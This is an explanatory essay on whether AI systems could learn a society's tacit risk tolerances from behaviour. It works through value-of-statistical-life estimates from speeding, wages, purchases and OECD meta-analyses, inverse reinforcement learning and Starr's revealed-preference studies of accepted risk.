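# Can AI systems infer a society's tacit risk tolerances from observed behaviour?

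## What is a tacit risk tolerance, and how could a machine learn one?

A risk tolerance is the rate at which a person or group will trade a chance of harm against a benefit, such as money, time or convenience. It is tacit when people act on it without ever stating it. Economists estimate such rates from wages, purchases and surveys, and governments use the results to judge whether a safety rule is worth its cost. Since about 2000, computer scientists have studied how a machine could learn what people want by watching what they do. An AI system that combined the two approaches might be able to learn how much danger a society will accept, and for what benefits.

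Driving above the speed limit is an everyday example. Steinbach, McDonough and colleagues (2026) surveyed 16,598 US drivers for *Attitudes Toward Speeding*, and only 21% said they never went well over the limit (10 mph over on residential and main roads, 15 mph over on highways). Going faster saves minutes but adds a small chance of death, and published statistics give a rough idea of this trade-off. US roads had 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2025, according to *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*, a release from NHTSA, the federal road safety agency. The WHO's *Road traffic injuries* gives a rule of thumb that each 1% rise in average speed raises the risk of a fatal crash by 4%.

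A driver who covers 30 miles at 66 mph instead of 60 arrives 2 minutes and 44 seconds sooner. The chance of a death on the trip rises by 40% from about 1 in 3 million, an increase of roughly 1 in 7.6 million. If enough drivers made the same choice, they would save about 344,000 hours, or 39 years, for each additional death. This estimate is crude because it averages over all roads, counts passengers and pedestrians as well as drivers, and applies a rule about general traffic speed to a single car. Still, the choice implies some rate of time saved per death, which hardly any driver has ever calculated.

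To compare this trade with others, economists convert it into money. The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the money traded per unit of death risk. Suppose that workers accept an extra $1,000 a year for an extra death risk of 1 in 10,000. Ten thousand such workers would receive $10 million between them, and on average one of them would die of the added risk each year:

VSL = $1,000 ÷ (1/10,000) = $10 million

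The OECD's *Mortality Risk Valuation in Policy Assessment* explains that the figure describes small changes in risk and does not put a value on any specific death.

Doing the same division for the speeding driver requires a dollar value for their time. Caltrans, California's transport department, lists a federal value of $21.80 an hour for local personal travel, which makes the time saved worth about a dollar. Dividing by the added risk gives $7.5 million. A driver who knew the odds and whose only reason to speed was to save time would therefore speed up if avoiding a statistical death was worth less than $7.5 million to them, and hold at 60 if it was worth more. One choice gives only a bound, so an observer who wants the rate itself needs to see where people switch across many choices on different terms. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical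 Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now sets the VSL at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. At that value, the faster trip is worthwhile only for someone whose time is worth more than about $41 an hour.

Governments make the same trade between time and risk of death on behalf of everyone. In 1987 the US federal government let states raise the speed limit on rural interstate roads from 55 to 65 mph. Ashenfelter and Greenstone, in *Using Mandated Speed Limits to Measure the Value of a Statistical Life*, estimated that the states that did so saved about 125,000 hours of travel per life lost, a rate of exchange implicit in their choice of limit.

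### Accepted, acceptable, revealed and stated

An accepted risk is one that people live with, while an acceptable risk is one that they would endorse or that is justified. The two can differ widely, as they do for smoking. Teaching material from The Open University puts deaths among Britain's 12 million smokers at about 1 in 120 a year, as of 2014, and notes that many smokers would call the risk unacceptable and say they are trying to give up. The same death rate among the country's 2.9 million holders of rail season tickets would kill more than 24,000 people a year, which neither passengers nor politicians would tolerate. In *Acceptable Risk*, Fischhoff (1994) argues that people should judge a risk together with the benefits of the technology that causes it, and should consider the views of everyone it may affect. On that account, a death rate alone cannot determine whether a risk is acceptable.

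An observer infers a revealed preference from what someone chose, such as a riskier job at higher pay, and a stated preference from an answer to a question, such as how much the person would pay for a safer road. The OECD points out that survey respondents don't actually have to pay, while workers and shoppers make choices with real money at stake but may not know how large the risk is. The two kinds of evidence can also conflict. In the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *2025 Traffic Safety Culture Index* (2026), 93% of US drivers rated texting or emailing at the wheel as very or extremely dangerous, and 28% reported doing it, so at least a fifth of drivers reported doing something they rated as that dangerous.

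Risk aversion, which is distinct from risk tolerance, means preferring a sure outcome to a gamble with the same average outcome, such as a guaranteed $50 to a coin toss for $100. It can also apply to deaths. A policy that will certainly kill ten people and one with a 1% chance of killing a thousand have the same expected number of deaths, so they count equally in a plain VSL calculation. A government that especially fears catastrophes would prefer the first policy. A machine that had learned only the VSL would miss this preference.

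### Working backwards from actions

Machine learning describes a decision-maker with a few standard parts. A state is the situation at a given moment: the road, the traffic, the current speed, how late the driver is. An action is something the driver can do there, such as speeding up or holding steady. A reward function is a rule that gives a number to each state or action, and the agent is taken to maximise the total over time. For the driver it might be as simple as

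reward = −(m × minutes spent) − (d × chance of death)

where m and d are weights. The ratio d/m is the driver's risk tolerance in this small model, in minutes per statistical death.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the programmer supplies a reward function and the machine finds the behaviour that earns the most reward. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward function that would explain observed behaviour. The method goes back to papers by Stuart Russell in 1998 and by Andrew Ng and Russell in 2000. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of both fields, shows that economists had already built much the same method under another name. The largest published application Rawat and Rust know of, from 2024, used 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved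 the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%.

The inference needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how preferences and beliefs turn into actions. The simplest assumption is that people always take the best available action. Real records break it at once, because the same driver speeds on Monday and not on Tuesday. Most work therefore assumes logit choice, in which better options are chosen more often but not always. Machine learning researchers call this Boltzmann rationality. The formula is

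P(a | s) = exp(β × Q(s, a)) ÷ Σ exp(β × Q(s, b))

P(a | s) is the probability that the person takes action a in state s. Q(s, a) is the total reward the person can expect from taking that action now and carrying on from there. The function exp raises the number e (about 2.718) to the given power, which keeps every term positive. The sum Σ runs over every action b open to the person, including a, so that the probabilities add up to one. The last symbol, β, measures how consistently the person picks the better option. (Rawat and Rust use the same letter for something else, the weight on future rewards.)

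If speeding beats holding steady by one unit of reward, a driver with β = 0 speeds half the time, a driver with β = 1 speeds 73% of the time and a driver with β = 3 speeds 95% of the time. To infer the weights m and d from recorded driving, a program guesses them, calculates how often a driver with those weights would take each action, and adjusts the guess to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. A speeding rate of 73% determines only the product of β and the difference in reward, so a driver with large stakes who chooses erratically would look the same as one with small stakes who chooses consistently. The ratio d/m avoids this particular problem because rescaling both weights leaves it unchanged.

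Researchers also disagree about where the randomness comes from. In the economic tradition that Rawat and Rust describe, the person chooses optimally but the observer sees only part of the situation, so a driver rushing to a hospital looks erratic to someone who knows only the speed. Other researchers use the same formula to represent mistakes. The choice of interpretation affects whether a burst of speeding counts as evidence of what the driver wants.

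### Forecasts, trade-offs and endorsement

A system trained on human behaviour might learn what people will do, what trade-off they care about, or what level of risk they would endorse. Accurate predictions of what they will do do not show that the system has learned either of the other two.

A program can forecast behaviour without a theory of motives. In imitation learning, it learns which actions follow which states. Such a program could predict speeds on American roads very well, yet have learned mostly how drivers respond to police enforcement. In a survey by Steinbach and colleagues, drivers typically expected enforcement to begin 10–12 mph over the limit, and more of them held back for fear of a ticket (79%) than for fear of a crash (72%). If the police changed their habits, the forecasts would fail. Economists estimate preferences so that they can predict behaviour when such conditions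 change. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, where taxes on new cars have long been so uniformly high that past data could not show what a cut would do. A team of economists instead estimated what Danish car owners wanted, and calculated how they would respond to taxes that nobody had tried.

The trade-off is harder to recover, because it depends on what people believe. If the driver at 66 mph thinks the added risk is half its true size, the same trip is consistent with a VSL of up to $15 million instead of $7.5 million. The speed record can't be used to tell a driver who cares little about death from one who underestimates the danger. Some drivers may not see a trade-off at all, since 49% in the survey agreed that driving with the flow of traffic was safer for them than obeying the limit. Redelmeier and Bayoumi (2010), in *Time Lost by Driving Fast in the United States*, calculated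 that if the average driver went 1 km/h faster, the total time that driver could expect to lose would rise by 26 seconds, because the greater risk of a crash outweighed the quicker travel. So either American drivers misjudged the odds or they wanted something besides time. The 2026 survey gives some support to the second explanation. A quarter of drivers said they often or always sped to arrive sooner, but 21% did it to avoid holding up traffic and 9% because they liked the feeling.

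Even an exact measure of the trade-off people make would not show whether they endorse it. Most of the surveyed drivers speed at least occasionally, and 88% support more police in places with a high potential for speed-related crashes, so many must favour stricter enforcement of a rule they break. Their support for more police may be better evidence of acceptable risk than their driving, which is evidence of accepted risk. Speed data also don't show what risk pedestrians find acceptable, because pedestrians appear in them only as a hazard, if at all.

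### Russell's argument and the doubt about it

The best-known argument for having machines learn from behaviour comes from the 2019 book *Human Compatible* by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Russell observes that people can almost never write down their objectives completely and correctly, so a capable machine with a fixed objective is likely to pursue the wrong one. His essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* restates the book's three principles. The machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences as far as possible, it should begin uncertain about what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them should be human behaviour. The argument applies well to tacit risk tolerances because they are preferences that people act on every day but could not put into a specification.

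Lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2024), an American engineering college, list the vast data on people's actions and on other people's reactions among the reasons the proposal may work. The reactions matter because a complaint about a reckless driver is evidence of what people find acceptable in a way that the driver's speed is not. Russell does not assume that people are perfectly rational, and the essay describes extensions of the approach to people who choose imperfectly and to people who do not know their own preferences. Russell (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence*, claims only that machines should be able to learn human preferences to the extent that behaviour reveals them.

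That condition may not hold. The record might contain only contradictory choices, with no stable rate behind them. A person may pay extra for a car with better brakes and then answer a text message at 70 mph. Estimates also differ between markets. The OECD cites a study in which American house prices imply a far lower value for avoiding death than wages or car purchases do. A machine that averaged such choices might produce a number that no one had ever acted on.

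A defender of Russell's view can answer that the observer missed the reason for each apparent contradiction. Perhaps the text was urgent, the driver misjudged the danger, or home buyers did not know how the risk varied from place to place. Some of these explanations are surely right. But an analyst who may add a new motive or false belief to explain every awkward choice can fit any record of behaviour, and the fitted reward function then predicts nothing. A stricter test would be to estimate the trade-off from one kind of choice, such as driving speed, and check whether it predicts another, such as how much the same people will pay for a safer car.

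## What do wages and purchases say about the price of risk?

Half a century of research on jobs and purchases allows a rough version of that test, rough because the studies mostly cover different people in each market. If a society had one stable rate for trading money against the risk of death, wages and prices should give similar estimates of it.

Most of the evidence comes from wages. *The Value of Risks to Life and Health* (Viscusi, 1993) credits Adam Smith with observing in 1776 that risky or unpleasant work has to pay extra. *The Value of Saving a Life* (Thaler and Rosen, 1976) gave one of the first modern estimates of that extra pay.

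### From a pay gap to a VSL

A direct comparison of pay in safe and dangerous jobs is misleading, because well-paid jobs tend to be safer. Viscusi explains that people choose more safety as they get richer, and that employers have more reason to protect skilled staff whom they have paid to train. In raw figures, danger can therefore appear to lower pay. Economists try to get round this with a hedonic wage equation, which treats a job as a bundle of features and estimates what each feature adds to the wage:

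w = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + c₁p + c₂q + c₃(q × B) + u

Here w is a worker's hourly wage, and the x terms are characteristics of the worker and the job, such as education and experience. The variable p is the yearly risk of death at work, q is the risk of a non-fatal injury, and B is the compensation an injured worker would receive. The last term, u, is everything the equation leaves out. A computer finds the values of a, the b's and the c's that bring predicted wages as close as possible to real ones.

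The VSL comes from c₁. Suppose that p counts deaths per 10,000 workers a year and c₁ turns out to be $0.50. Similar workers then earn 50 cents an hour more for each extra 1-in-10,000 risk of death, or $1,000 over a working year of 2,000 hours:

VSL = $0.50 × 2,000 × 10,000 = $10 million

Many studies use the logarithm of the wage instead, which makes c₁ a proportion. For someone earning $50,000, a c₁ of 0.02 also means $1,000 a year, so the VSL is the same.

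According to Viscusi, attempts to estimate such equations before the 1970s mostly failed because researchers lacked detailed data on individual workers. Industry averages combine people with different preferences and firms with different costs. Even with better data, the result still depends on the analyst's choices. The OECD's *Theory and methods of mortality risk valuation*, a chapter of its 2025 report, describes an Australian study by Reynolds, Nahm and MacMillan in which the VSL ranged from A$9.7 million to A$34.9 million (about US$6.9 million to US$24 million), depending on how they specified the equation.

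### The workers behind the line

The fitted line of pay against risk looks like a description of what workers in general want, but it shows something narrower. In Viscusi's account, safety costs employers money, so a firm can offer either a safer job or a better-paid one for the same profit. Each worker then chooses the offer that gives the highest expected utility, where utility is a measure of how good an outcome is for that person:

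Z = (1 − p) × U(w) + p × V(w)

U(w) is the utility of earning w in good health and V(w) the utility after an injury. The extra pay that would just make up for a small increase in risk is

dw/dp = [U(w) − V(w)] ÷ [(1 − p) × U′(w) + p × V′(w)]

The numerator is how much worse injury is than health, and the denominator is the value of one more dollar. The model assumes only that people prefer health to injury and more money to less. It does not require risk aversion, so even someone who enjoys gambling with money would want extra pay for a dangerous job.

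People want different amounts of extra pay for the same risk, and this determines which jobs they take. In a simple example, one job is safe, a second pays $1,000 a year more than the safe job for an extra death risk of 1 in 10,000, and a third pays $4,000 more than the safe job for an extra risk of 5 in 10,000. For each additional 1 in 10,000, Ana would want at least $1,500, Ben $900 and Cal $600, so Ana stays in the safe job, Ben takes the second and Cal takes the third. Their values of a statistical life (VSLs) are $15 million, $9 million and $6 million. An economist who saw only the wages would calculate $10 million from the first step in pay and $7.5 million from the next, and neither figure matches anyone in the example. Nor does Cal's wage show what Ben would accept for the same job, since Ben would want at least $4,500 more than the safe job pays, not $4,000.

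With enough jobs on offer, the slope of the line relating wages to risk at each worker's own job would match the rate at which that worker would trade pay for a small change in risk, but it would not show what the worker would want for a large one. The line would trace workers' preferences if all workers were alike, or the cost of making work safer if all firms were. Workers and firms both vary in real labour markets, so a program that fitted wages perfectly would have learned market prices rather than anyone's reward function.

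Kniesner and Viscusi (2019), in *The value of a statistical life*, define the VSL as the rate at which people trade money for small changes in their risk of death. They put it at around $10 million for the United States in 2017 dollars. Payson, Dwyer and Payson (2026), in *The True Value of, the Value of a Statistical Life (VSL)*, object that if people traded money for risk at a constant rate, they would accept a high chance of death for a proportionally large sum. That is a good reason not to apply a VSL to large risks, but it doesn't refute the rate for small ones.

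### Cars, smoke alarms and houses

The consumer market method uses what people spend on their own safety, such as safer cars, helmets, fire alarms or a home in a cleaner part of town. It has the advantage of covering people without jobs. The OECD explains that, in theory, a rational consumer keeps buying safety until the last improvement costs as much as it is worth to them.

However, many safety products don't come in small steps. Suppose a $20 smoke alarm cuts the buyer's risk of death by 1 in 50,000 over its life. Buying it shows that the buyer's VSL is at least $1 million, but someone with a VSL of $10 million would buy the same alarm. An analyst who treated the price as the alarm's full value to the average buyer would underestimate that buyer's VSL. Cars and houses vary more finely, so economists can fit a price equation much like the wage equation that also includes features such as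 size or comfort.

Estimates vary widely even within one market. The OECD's *Potential VSL adjustment factors* cites O'Brien's study of American car purchases, in which the VSL rose and then fell with the buyer's age, ranging from $1.9 million to $19.2 million. The house-price study by Bishop and colleagues, mentioned earlier, found that older Americans could lower their yearly risk of death by 0.1 percentage points by choosing where to live, at an implied cost of less than $3,453 a year for a 67-year-old and less than $629 for an 87-year-old. Dividing these costs by the change in risk gives VSLs below about $3.5 million and $0.6 million.

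### What 156 studies add up to

The OECD's report pools this evidence with survey results from around the world. *Sources and characteristics of meta-data on VSL*, also from the OECD, describes the search, whose method the researchers registered in advance. They found 1,561 records and, after removing duplicates and those that did not meet their criteria, kept 156 studies published between 2009 and January 2024. Of these, 100 used stated preferences and 56 used revealed preferences, nearly always inferred from wages. The researchers converted every estimate to 2022 US dollars, adjusted for differences in purchasing power, and dropped 47 extreme values.

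That left 2,449 estimates, because many studies report several. The main model, which the OECD's *Meta-analysis method and preliminary unadjusted VSL estimates* sets out, treats each one as a sum:

estimate = overall mean + method effect + study effect + within-study effect + sampling error

The model calculates the size of each kind of variation and gives more weight to precise estimates, so a study with fifty estimates doesn't count fifty times as much as a study with one.

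| Countries | Studies | Estimates | Mean VSL ($ million) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 156 | 2,449 | 5.5 | 3.7–7.2 |
| High-income | 113 | 2,016 | 7.1 | 5.7–8.6 |
| Low- and middle-income | 43 | 433 | 0.9 | 0.3–1.5 |
| OECD members | 108 | 1,928 | 7.1 | 5.4–8.8 |
| United States | 38 | 1,042 | 7.2 | 5.4–8.9 |
| European Union | 36 | 467 | 7.6 | 6.4–8.9 |

The intervals describe uncertainty about the averages. Individual estimates vary far more, with a standard deviation of $7.9 million around a simple average of $6.8 million.

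The OECD's *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis* adjusts these means for income and arrives at $7.1 million for its members, $8.4 million for the EU and $8.5 million for the United States. The adjustment lowers the global figure to $2.7 million, because the original studies came disproportionately from rich countries. In 2012, the OECD recommended a value for its members that would be worth $4.6 million today after inflation and income growth. The new figure is about 50% higher, but the OECD also changed its data and statistical methods, so the increase is not good evidence that people have become more careful. The earlier report used only surveys and recommended a median instead of a mean.

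The choice of method affects the result a good deal.

| Method | What people do | Mean VSL, all countries ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonic wage | Take jobs with different pay and risk | 8.4 |
| Choice experiment | Choose between described options in a survey | 6.5 |
| Contingent valuation | Say what they would pay for less risk | 4.2 |
| Consumer market | Buy safer products or homes | 3.5 |

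Among the newer studies, the mean is $5.1 million for stated preferences and $5.7 million for revealed preferences. The OECD takes this as a sign that the two approaches measure the same thing. In older studies the plain averages were further apart, at $6.8 million for surveys and $12.9 million for wages. The gap narrowed partly because the newer revealed preference data include consumer market studies, which the older data did not. Wages and purchases both reflect real choices with money at stake, yet the wage figure is more than twice the purchase figure. Averaging the two brings the revealed preference mean close to the survey mean but does not resolve that difference.

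The gap between VSL estimates from wages and those from purchases is uncertain, since only nine of the newer studies use consumer markets. In the OECD's simplest comparison that adjusts for income, purchase estimates are about $2.5 million lower than wage estimates. With more controls, the difference shrinks to about $1 million and could easily be due to chance. The OECD does not know why purchases give lower values. On this evidence, an AI system that learned a VSL from wages could not safely use it to predict what people would pay for a safer car.

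In *A two-stage random-effects estimator for meta-analyses of the value per statistical life*, Newbold, Dockins and colleagues (2025) used a smaller, more selective set of 113 American estimates from 19 studies. They suggest a central value of about $8 million in 2020 dollars, with a reasonable range of $6 million to $10 million. After accounting for inflation, that is close to the OECD's adjusted figure for the United States, though both are well below the $14.2 million that the U.S. Department of Transportation uses. Newbold and colleagues present their figure mainly to demonstrate a new statistical method. They also list earlier meta-analyses with results from $0.2 million to $14.4 million, so the recent agreement may depend partly on which reviews are compared.

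The two reviews disagree about how estimates have changed over time. In the OECD's data, values fall by roughly $0.15 million with each year of newer evidence, once income and method are held constant. Newbold and colleagues found that American estimates rose by $0.4–0.6 million a year. Either trend would matter for government values based on old data. Cropper, Joiner and Krupnick (2023), in *Revisiting EPA's VSL*, noted that the US Environmental Protection Agency based its figure on 22 studies from 1974 to 1991, and judged the recent research good enough to replace them.

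### Why richer people have a higher VSL

Income explains much of the gap in VSL between countries. Economists describe the relationship with an elasticity, the percentage by which the VSL rises when income rises by 1%. The OECD recommends using an elasticity of 1. Most of its estimates are at or slightly above that, within a range of 0.5 to 1.5. Suppose a group of countries has a VSL of $8 million and another country has a quarter of the group's income. An elasticity of 1 gives that country a VSL of $2 million, while 0.5 gives $4 million and 1.5 gives $1 million.

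These elasticities come mostly from comparing countries, and there is much less evidence on how the VSL changes as a single country gets richer. When researchers repeated a survey in China after 11 years, the VSL had risen 25-fold. Income growth alone would explain that rise only if the elasticity were about 3, so people may also have become more concerned about safety.

The formula for the wage trade-off suggests why income matters. The bottom of the fraction is the worth of an extra dollar, which is greater for someone who has few of them. A poor worker may want to stay alive just as much as a rich one and still have a much lower VSL. An observer who sees only the rate of exchange can't tell whether it is low because people care less about death or because they need the money more. (Whether governments should use lower values for poorer people is a separate question of fairness.)

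### Estimates that never reach print

All these averages rely on the studies that researchers chose to report and journals chose to publish. Results that look wrong or uninteresting, such as a VSL near zero, are less likely to appear, which is called publication bias. Suppose the true VSL is $2 million and a small study has a standard error, or typical chance error, of $3 million. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when it is at least about two standard errors from zero, which here means an estimate of $5.9 million or more. If only significant results get published, every published study of this kind will report roughly three times the true VSL or more.

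Large, precise studies depend less on luck to detect a real effect, so their estimates should be less distorted. Statisticians therefore check whether imprecise studies report higher values. If so, one common correction is to fit a line through the estimates and extrapolate to a study with no sampling error.

Correcting for publication selection bias can greatly reduce these estimates. Doucouliagos, Stanley and Giles (2012), in *Are estimates of the value of a statistical life exaggerated?*, found that the correction cut the average from hedonic wage studies by 70–80%. Masterman and Viscusi (2020), in *Publication Selection Biases in Stated Preference Estimates*, attributed about 90% of the average from surveys to this bias. Cuts of that size would reduce the OECD's wage figure from $8.4 million to between $1.7 million and $2.5 million, and its newer survey figure from $5.1 million to about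 $0.5 million.

The OECD did not apply them, and gives several reasons:

- The evidence of bias in VSL research is still limited.
- The tests assume that an estimate and its standard error are unrelated. Where studies reported no standard error, the OECD had filled one in from the size of the estimate, which breaks that assumption.
- A lopsided pattern does not reveal its own cause. Many surveys use statistical methods that rule out a negative willingness to pay, so low values can be missing even if nobody suppressed them.
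- No official guidance that the OECD knows of recommends such a correction.

The second and third points are serious. Income can create the same pattern without any selection, because a given percentage premium produces both a larger VSL and a larger standard error in a high-wage country. The lack of official guidance is a weaker reason, since it shows only that other agencies have not made the correction either. The OECD searched for unpublished work and kept negative estimates, but only about 2.5% of the estimates in its full dataset are zero or below. It also found that, with other factors held constant, estimates in peer-reviewed journals were about $2.4 million higher than other estimates. Selective publication would produce that difference, but better research in those journals might also produce it.

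Viscusi's defence of the wage studies depends on the quality of their data. In *The Role of Publication Selection Bias*, he found no statistically significant bias among studies that used the Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries (CFOI), the official US count of deaths at work. In *Best Estimate Selection Bias in the Value of a Statistical Life*, Viscusi (2017) found more bias in sets containing one preferred estimate per study than in the full set of reported estimates. After correction, the full set gave a value of about $8.8 million per statistical life. Newbold and colleagues found that one common correction lowered their wage-based values by less than $1 million and most of the survey values by $2 million or more.

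If Viscusi is right about both wages and surveys, the agreement between stated and revealed preferences largely disappears, because the corrected survey values never exceed $1 million, a small fraction of the corrected wage value. Masterman and Viscusi suggest that researchers in other rich countries may have used American results to judge which values of a statistical life (VSL) were believable. If so, the two methods can produce similar estimates because researchers expect the same answer, and an AI system trained on the published literature would learn that expectation along with any real preference.

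### What workers know about the danger

A wage equation normally uses official death rates, while a worker chooses a job on the basis of what he or she believes. Suppose again that a job pays $1,000 extra and the recorded additional risk is 1 in 10,000, which gives a VSL of $10 million. A worker who thinks the risk is only 1 in 50,000 is asking for $1,000 to bear a fifth of the danger, and the VSL behind that choice is $50 million. If the worker thinks the risk is 1 in 2,000, it is $2 million. The wage and the death rate are identical in all three cases. In general,

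estimated VSL = worker's own VSL × (believed extra risk ÷ recorded extra risk)

so the method reports too low a value for workers who underestimate the danger and too high a value for those who exaggerate it. More wage data would not help, because the equation contains two unknowns and the data determine only their product. Asking workers how dangerous they think their jobs are would help, and Viscusi notes that some datasets include such answers.

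Payson and colleagues see a contradiction in the usual assumption that workers know the risks, because regulators hire epidemiologists and engineers to discover workplace dangers that ordinary people don't know about. The objection is strongest for slow, hidden hazards such as asbestos. Wage studies mostly measure accidental deaths, which are easier for workers to notice, but a worker can notice that logging is dangerous without knowing whether the risk is 1 in 2,000 or 1 in 10,000.

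### Missing features and noisy death rates

Dangerous jobs are often also dirty, loud or far from home. If the equation leaves out these features, the extra pay for them is counted as pay for the risk of death, and the VSL comes out too high. Leaving out ability can have the opposite effect, because capable workers can get jobs that are both safe and well paid. Timmins and co-authors show that a related problem arises when people choose occupations that suit their particular skills. A worker who is unusually good at climbing may earn more as a roofer than in a shop for reasons unrelated to danger.

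Defenders have tried to remove some of these differences by comparing more similar people. Aldy compared the two members of a couple, which removes the effect of anything they share, such as where they live. The resulting VSLs were less sensitive to the choice of equation than ordinary estimates. This eases the concern about shared traits, but partners can still differ in skill and in other features of their jobs.

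Risk data also contain chance errors. An occupation with 20,000 workers and a true death rate of 1 in 10,000 would average two deaths a year, but it would have none in about one year in seven and four or more about as often. An analyst who used a single year's count would often rank jobs wrongly. Such errors push c₁ towards zero. If they accounted for half the variation in recorded risk, the estimated VSL would be about $5 million when the true value was $10 million.

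The CFOI was meant to count workplace deaths more completely. In the OECD's comparison, estimates from revealed preference studies that used it averaged $5.3 million, against $9.9 million for those that did not. The two groups also differ in country and method, so the gap isn't due to better data alone. Still, the choice of death statistics could plausibly change the estimate more than most differences in workers' attitudes to risk would.

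### Whether dangerous work pays extra at all

Some critics doubt that employers pay more for dangerous work. A New York Times article illustrated the VSL with lumberjacks who receive an extra $1,000 a year for a 1-in-1,000 risk of death. *The myth of wage compensation for hazardous work rears its ugly head* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, replied that the example was probably invented. It accepts the economist Peter Dorman's argument that there is no evidence that workers demand higher wages for deadlier jobs. An earlier post, *Risk without reward* (2023), quotes a critique that places Viscusi's research in a "freedom of contract" tradition, which trusts workers and employers to settle safety between themselves. The critique contrasts this with the view that employers have more power than workers and that public rules should compensate for this.

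Payson and colleagues add that people desperate for work may take dangerous jobs at low wages, which could explain why some datasets show negative premiums. Viscusi had earlier explained them by noting that richer workers choose safer jobs, which makes a premium hard to detect without good data on education and experience. Both explanations could be true of the same labour market, but they have different implications for a VSL. On Viscusi's account, better controls would reveal what workers want, whereas the wages of desperate workers mainly reflect what alternatives they had.

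Evidence on unemployment supports a middle position. Bender and Mridha note that the standard theory assumes workers can always find a job without the unwanted feature. When they allowed for local unemployment in US survey data, they found that ordinary estimates of the extra pay for injury risk were too low, sometimes by a large margin. Their results show that danger pay exists but shrinks where jobs are scarce. If a factory closes and its former workers compete for jobs at a sawmill, the mill can pay less for the same risk. An economist would then estimate a lower value of a statistical life (VSL) for these workers, even though their attitude to danger had not changed.

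## Do accident records and public decisions show what a society accepts?

Wages and prices cover only the risks that employers pay people to take or that shoppers pay to avoid. They don't cover the risk of living near a power station, which nobody is paid to take, or the risk that comes with a speed limit, which no driver sets alone. To study risks like these, researchers have looked at national accident records and government decisions.

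### Starr's rules for acceptable risk

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), Chauncey Starr looked for general rules about how much danger the public will tolerate from technology. Starr, then dean of engineering at UCLA, argued that society had reached acceptable balances of benefit and harm by trial, error and correction. People complain about a technology that kills too many for what it offers, and engineers or lawmakers make it safer until the complaints die down. If that process is complete, the death rate from an established activity shows roughly how much risk the public will accept for its benefits.

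The method needs two assumptions, which Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, quote from Starr's paper. Accident records must be good enough to reveal consistent patterns, and the preferences behind them must last long enough to predict what people will accept later. Starr compared accident rates with wages in mining, then estimated the risks and benefits of a range of activities. Some were voluntary. Others, which Starr counted as involuntary, were motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Three patterns seemed to emerge:

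- The public will accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones.
- The accepted risk rises with roughly the third power of the benefit, so people would tolerate eight times the risk for twice the benefit.
- The risk of death from disease acts as a yardstick for other risks. As car travel became almost universal, its death rate had levelled off just below that of disease.

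In a January 1970 newspaper column, the biologist Joshua Lederberg used such figures to discuss nuclear power. He explained that Starr put the deaths connected with conventional electricity at four a year for each large power station. If the public accepts that rate, and a nuclear accident would cause ten fatal cancers, a nuclear station could have an accident every two and a half years and still meet the standard. But its owners would want it to last at least 30 years to recover their investment, so they would insist on far greater safety than the public supposedly required.

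Lederberg replied that people face the two risks in different markets. A household can reduce its own risk of electrocution with safe wiring and careful habits, and what it spends on them shows how much it values that safety. It has no comparable way to buy protection from a reactor. Starr answered in a letter from UCLA (1970) that home wiring is the same whichever kind of station supplies the power, and that the paper described a historical balance without advocating any standard. That answers the point about wiring, but Lederberg's broader point still holds, because a death rate is evidence of acceptance only if people had some way to refuse the risk.

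### Refitting the curves

Otway and Cohen noticed that other writers were treating Starr's patterns almost as laws of behaviour. They used a computer to find the curves that best fit Starr's own data.

| Data | Power of benefit in Starr's paper | Power after refitting |
|---|---|---|
| Miners' wages | About 3 | About 1 |
| Voluntary activities | About 3 | 1.8 |
| Involuntary activities | About 3 | About 6 |

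The mining result changed because Starr had treated the whole wage as payment for danger. Otway and Cohen estimated that a miner in no danger would still have earned about $2 an hour in 1967. Suppose that miners in one pit earn $2.70 an hour and miners in another, with twice the accident rate, earn $3.40. Total pay is 26% higher for double the risk, so risk rises with roughly the third power of pay. After subtracting $2 from each wage, the danger pay is $0.70 in one pit and $1.40 in the other, so it doubles with the risk. Neither version fits the fact that large coal mines generally paid more than small ones and had fewer accidents.

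Starr had only four data points for involuntary activities. One of them, natural hazards, had no measured benefit, so its position on the graph was arbitrary. Otway and Cohen left it out and fitted a curve to the other three, though they acknowledged that three points are too few to establish any law. Their refit also undermines the famous ratio of 1,000 between accepted voluntary and involuntary risks. If accepted risk rises with benefit to the power 1.8 for voluntary activities and to the power 6 for involuntary ones, the ratio depends on the size of the benefit. A ratio of 1,000 at one level of benefit would shrink to 1 if the benefit were about five times as large.

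Measuring the benefit caused as much trouble as fitting the curve. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person a year by estimating how much of the economy would disappear without it. Otway and Cohen showed that valuing it by the industry's share of national output gave at most about $100. If accepted risk rises with the cube of the benefit, a tenfold difference in benefit corresponds to a thousandfold difference in accepted risk, which is as large as the gap Starr found between voluntary and involuntary activities. An AI system could fit curves to far more accident data than Starr had, but someone would still have to decide what electricity is worth.

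Rising incomes offer a simpler explanation than the disease yardstick. While participation in car travel rose about sevenfold, Americans' real disposable income roughly quadrupled. More people may have driven because they could afford cars, regardless of the death rate.

### Asking people whether the balance is right

In 1978, a group of psychologists tested Starr's central assumption by surveying 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation. The participants gave numerical ratings of how risky each of 30 activities and technologies was, how much benefit it brought and how much risk would be acceptable.

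If society had already balanced risks against benefits, participants should have given higher benefit ratings to the activities they rated as riskier. The psychologists found little systematic relationship between the two ratings, and participants generally considered current risks too high. However, the level of risk that participants would accept did rise with the benefit they saw in an activity.

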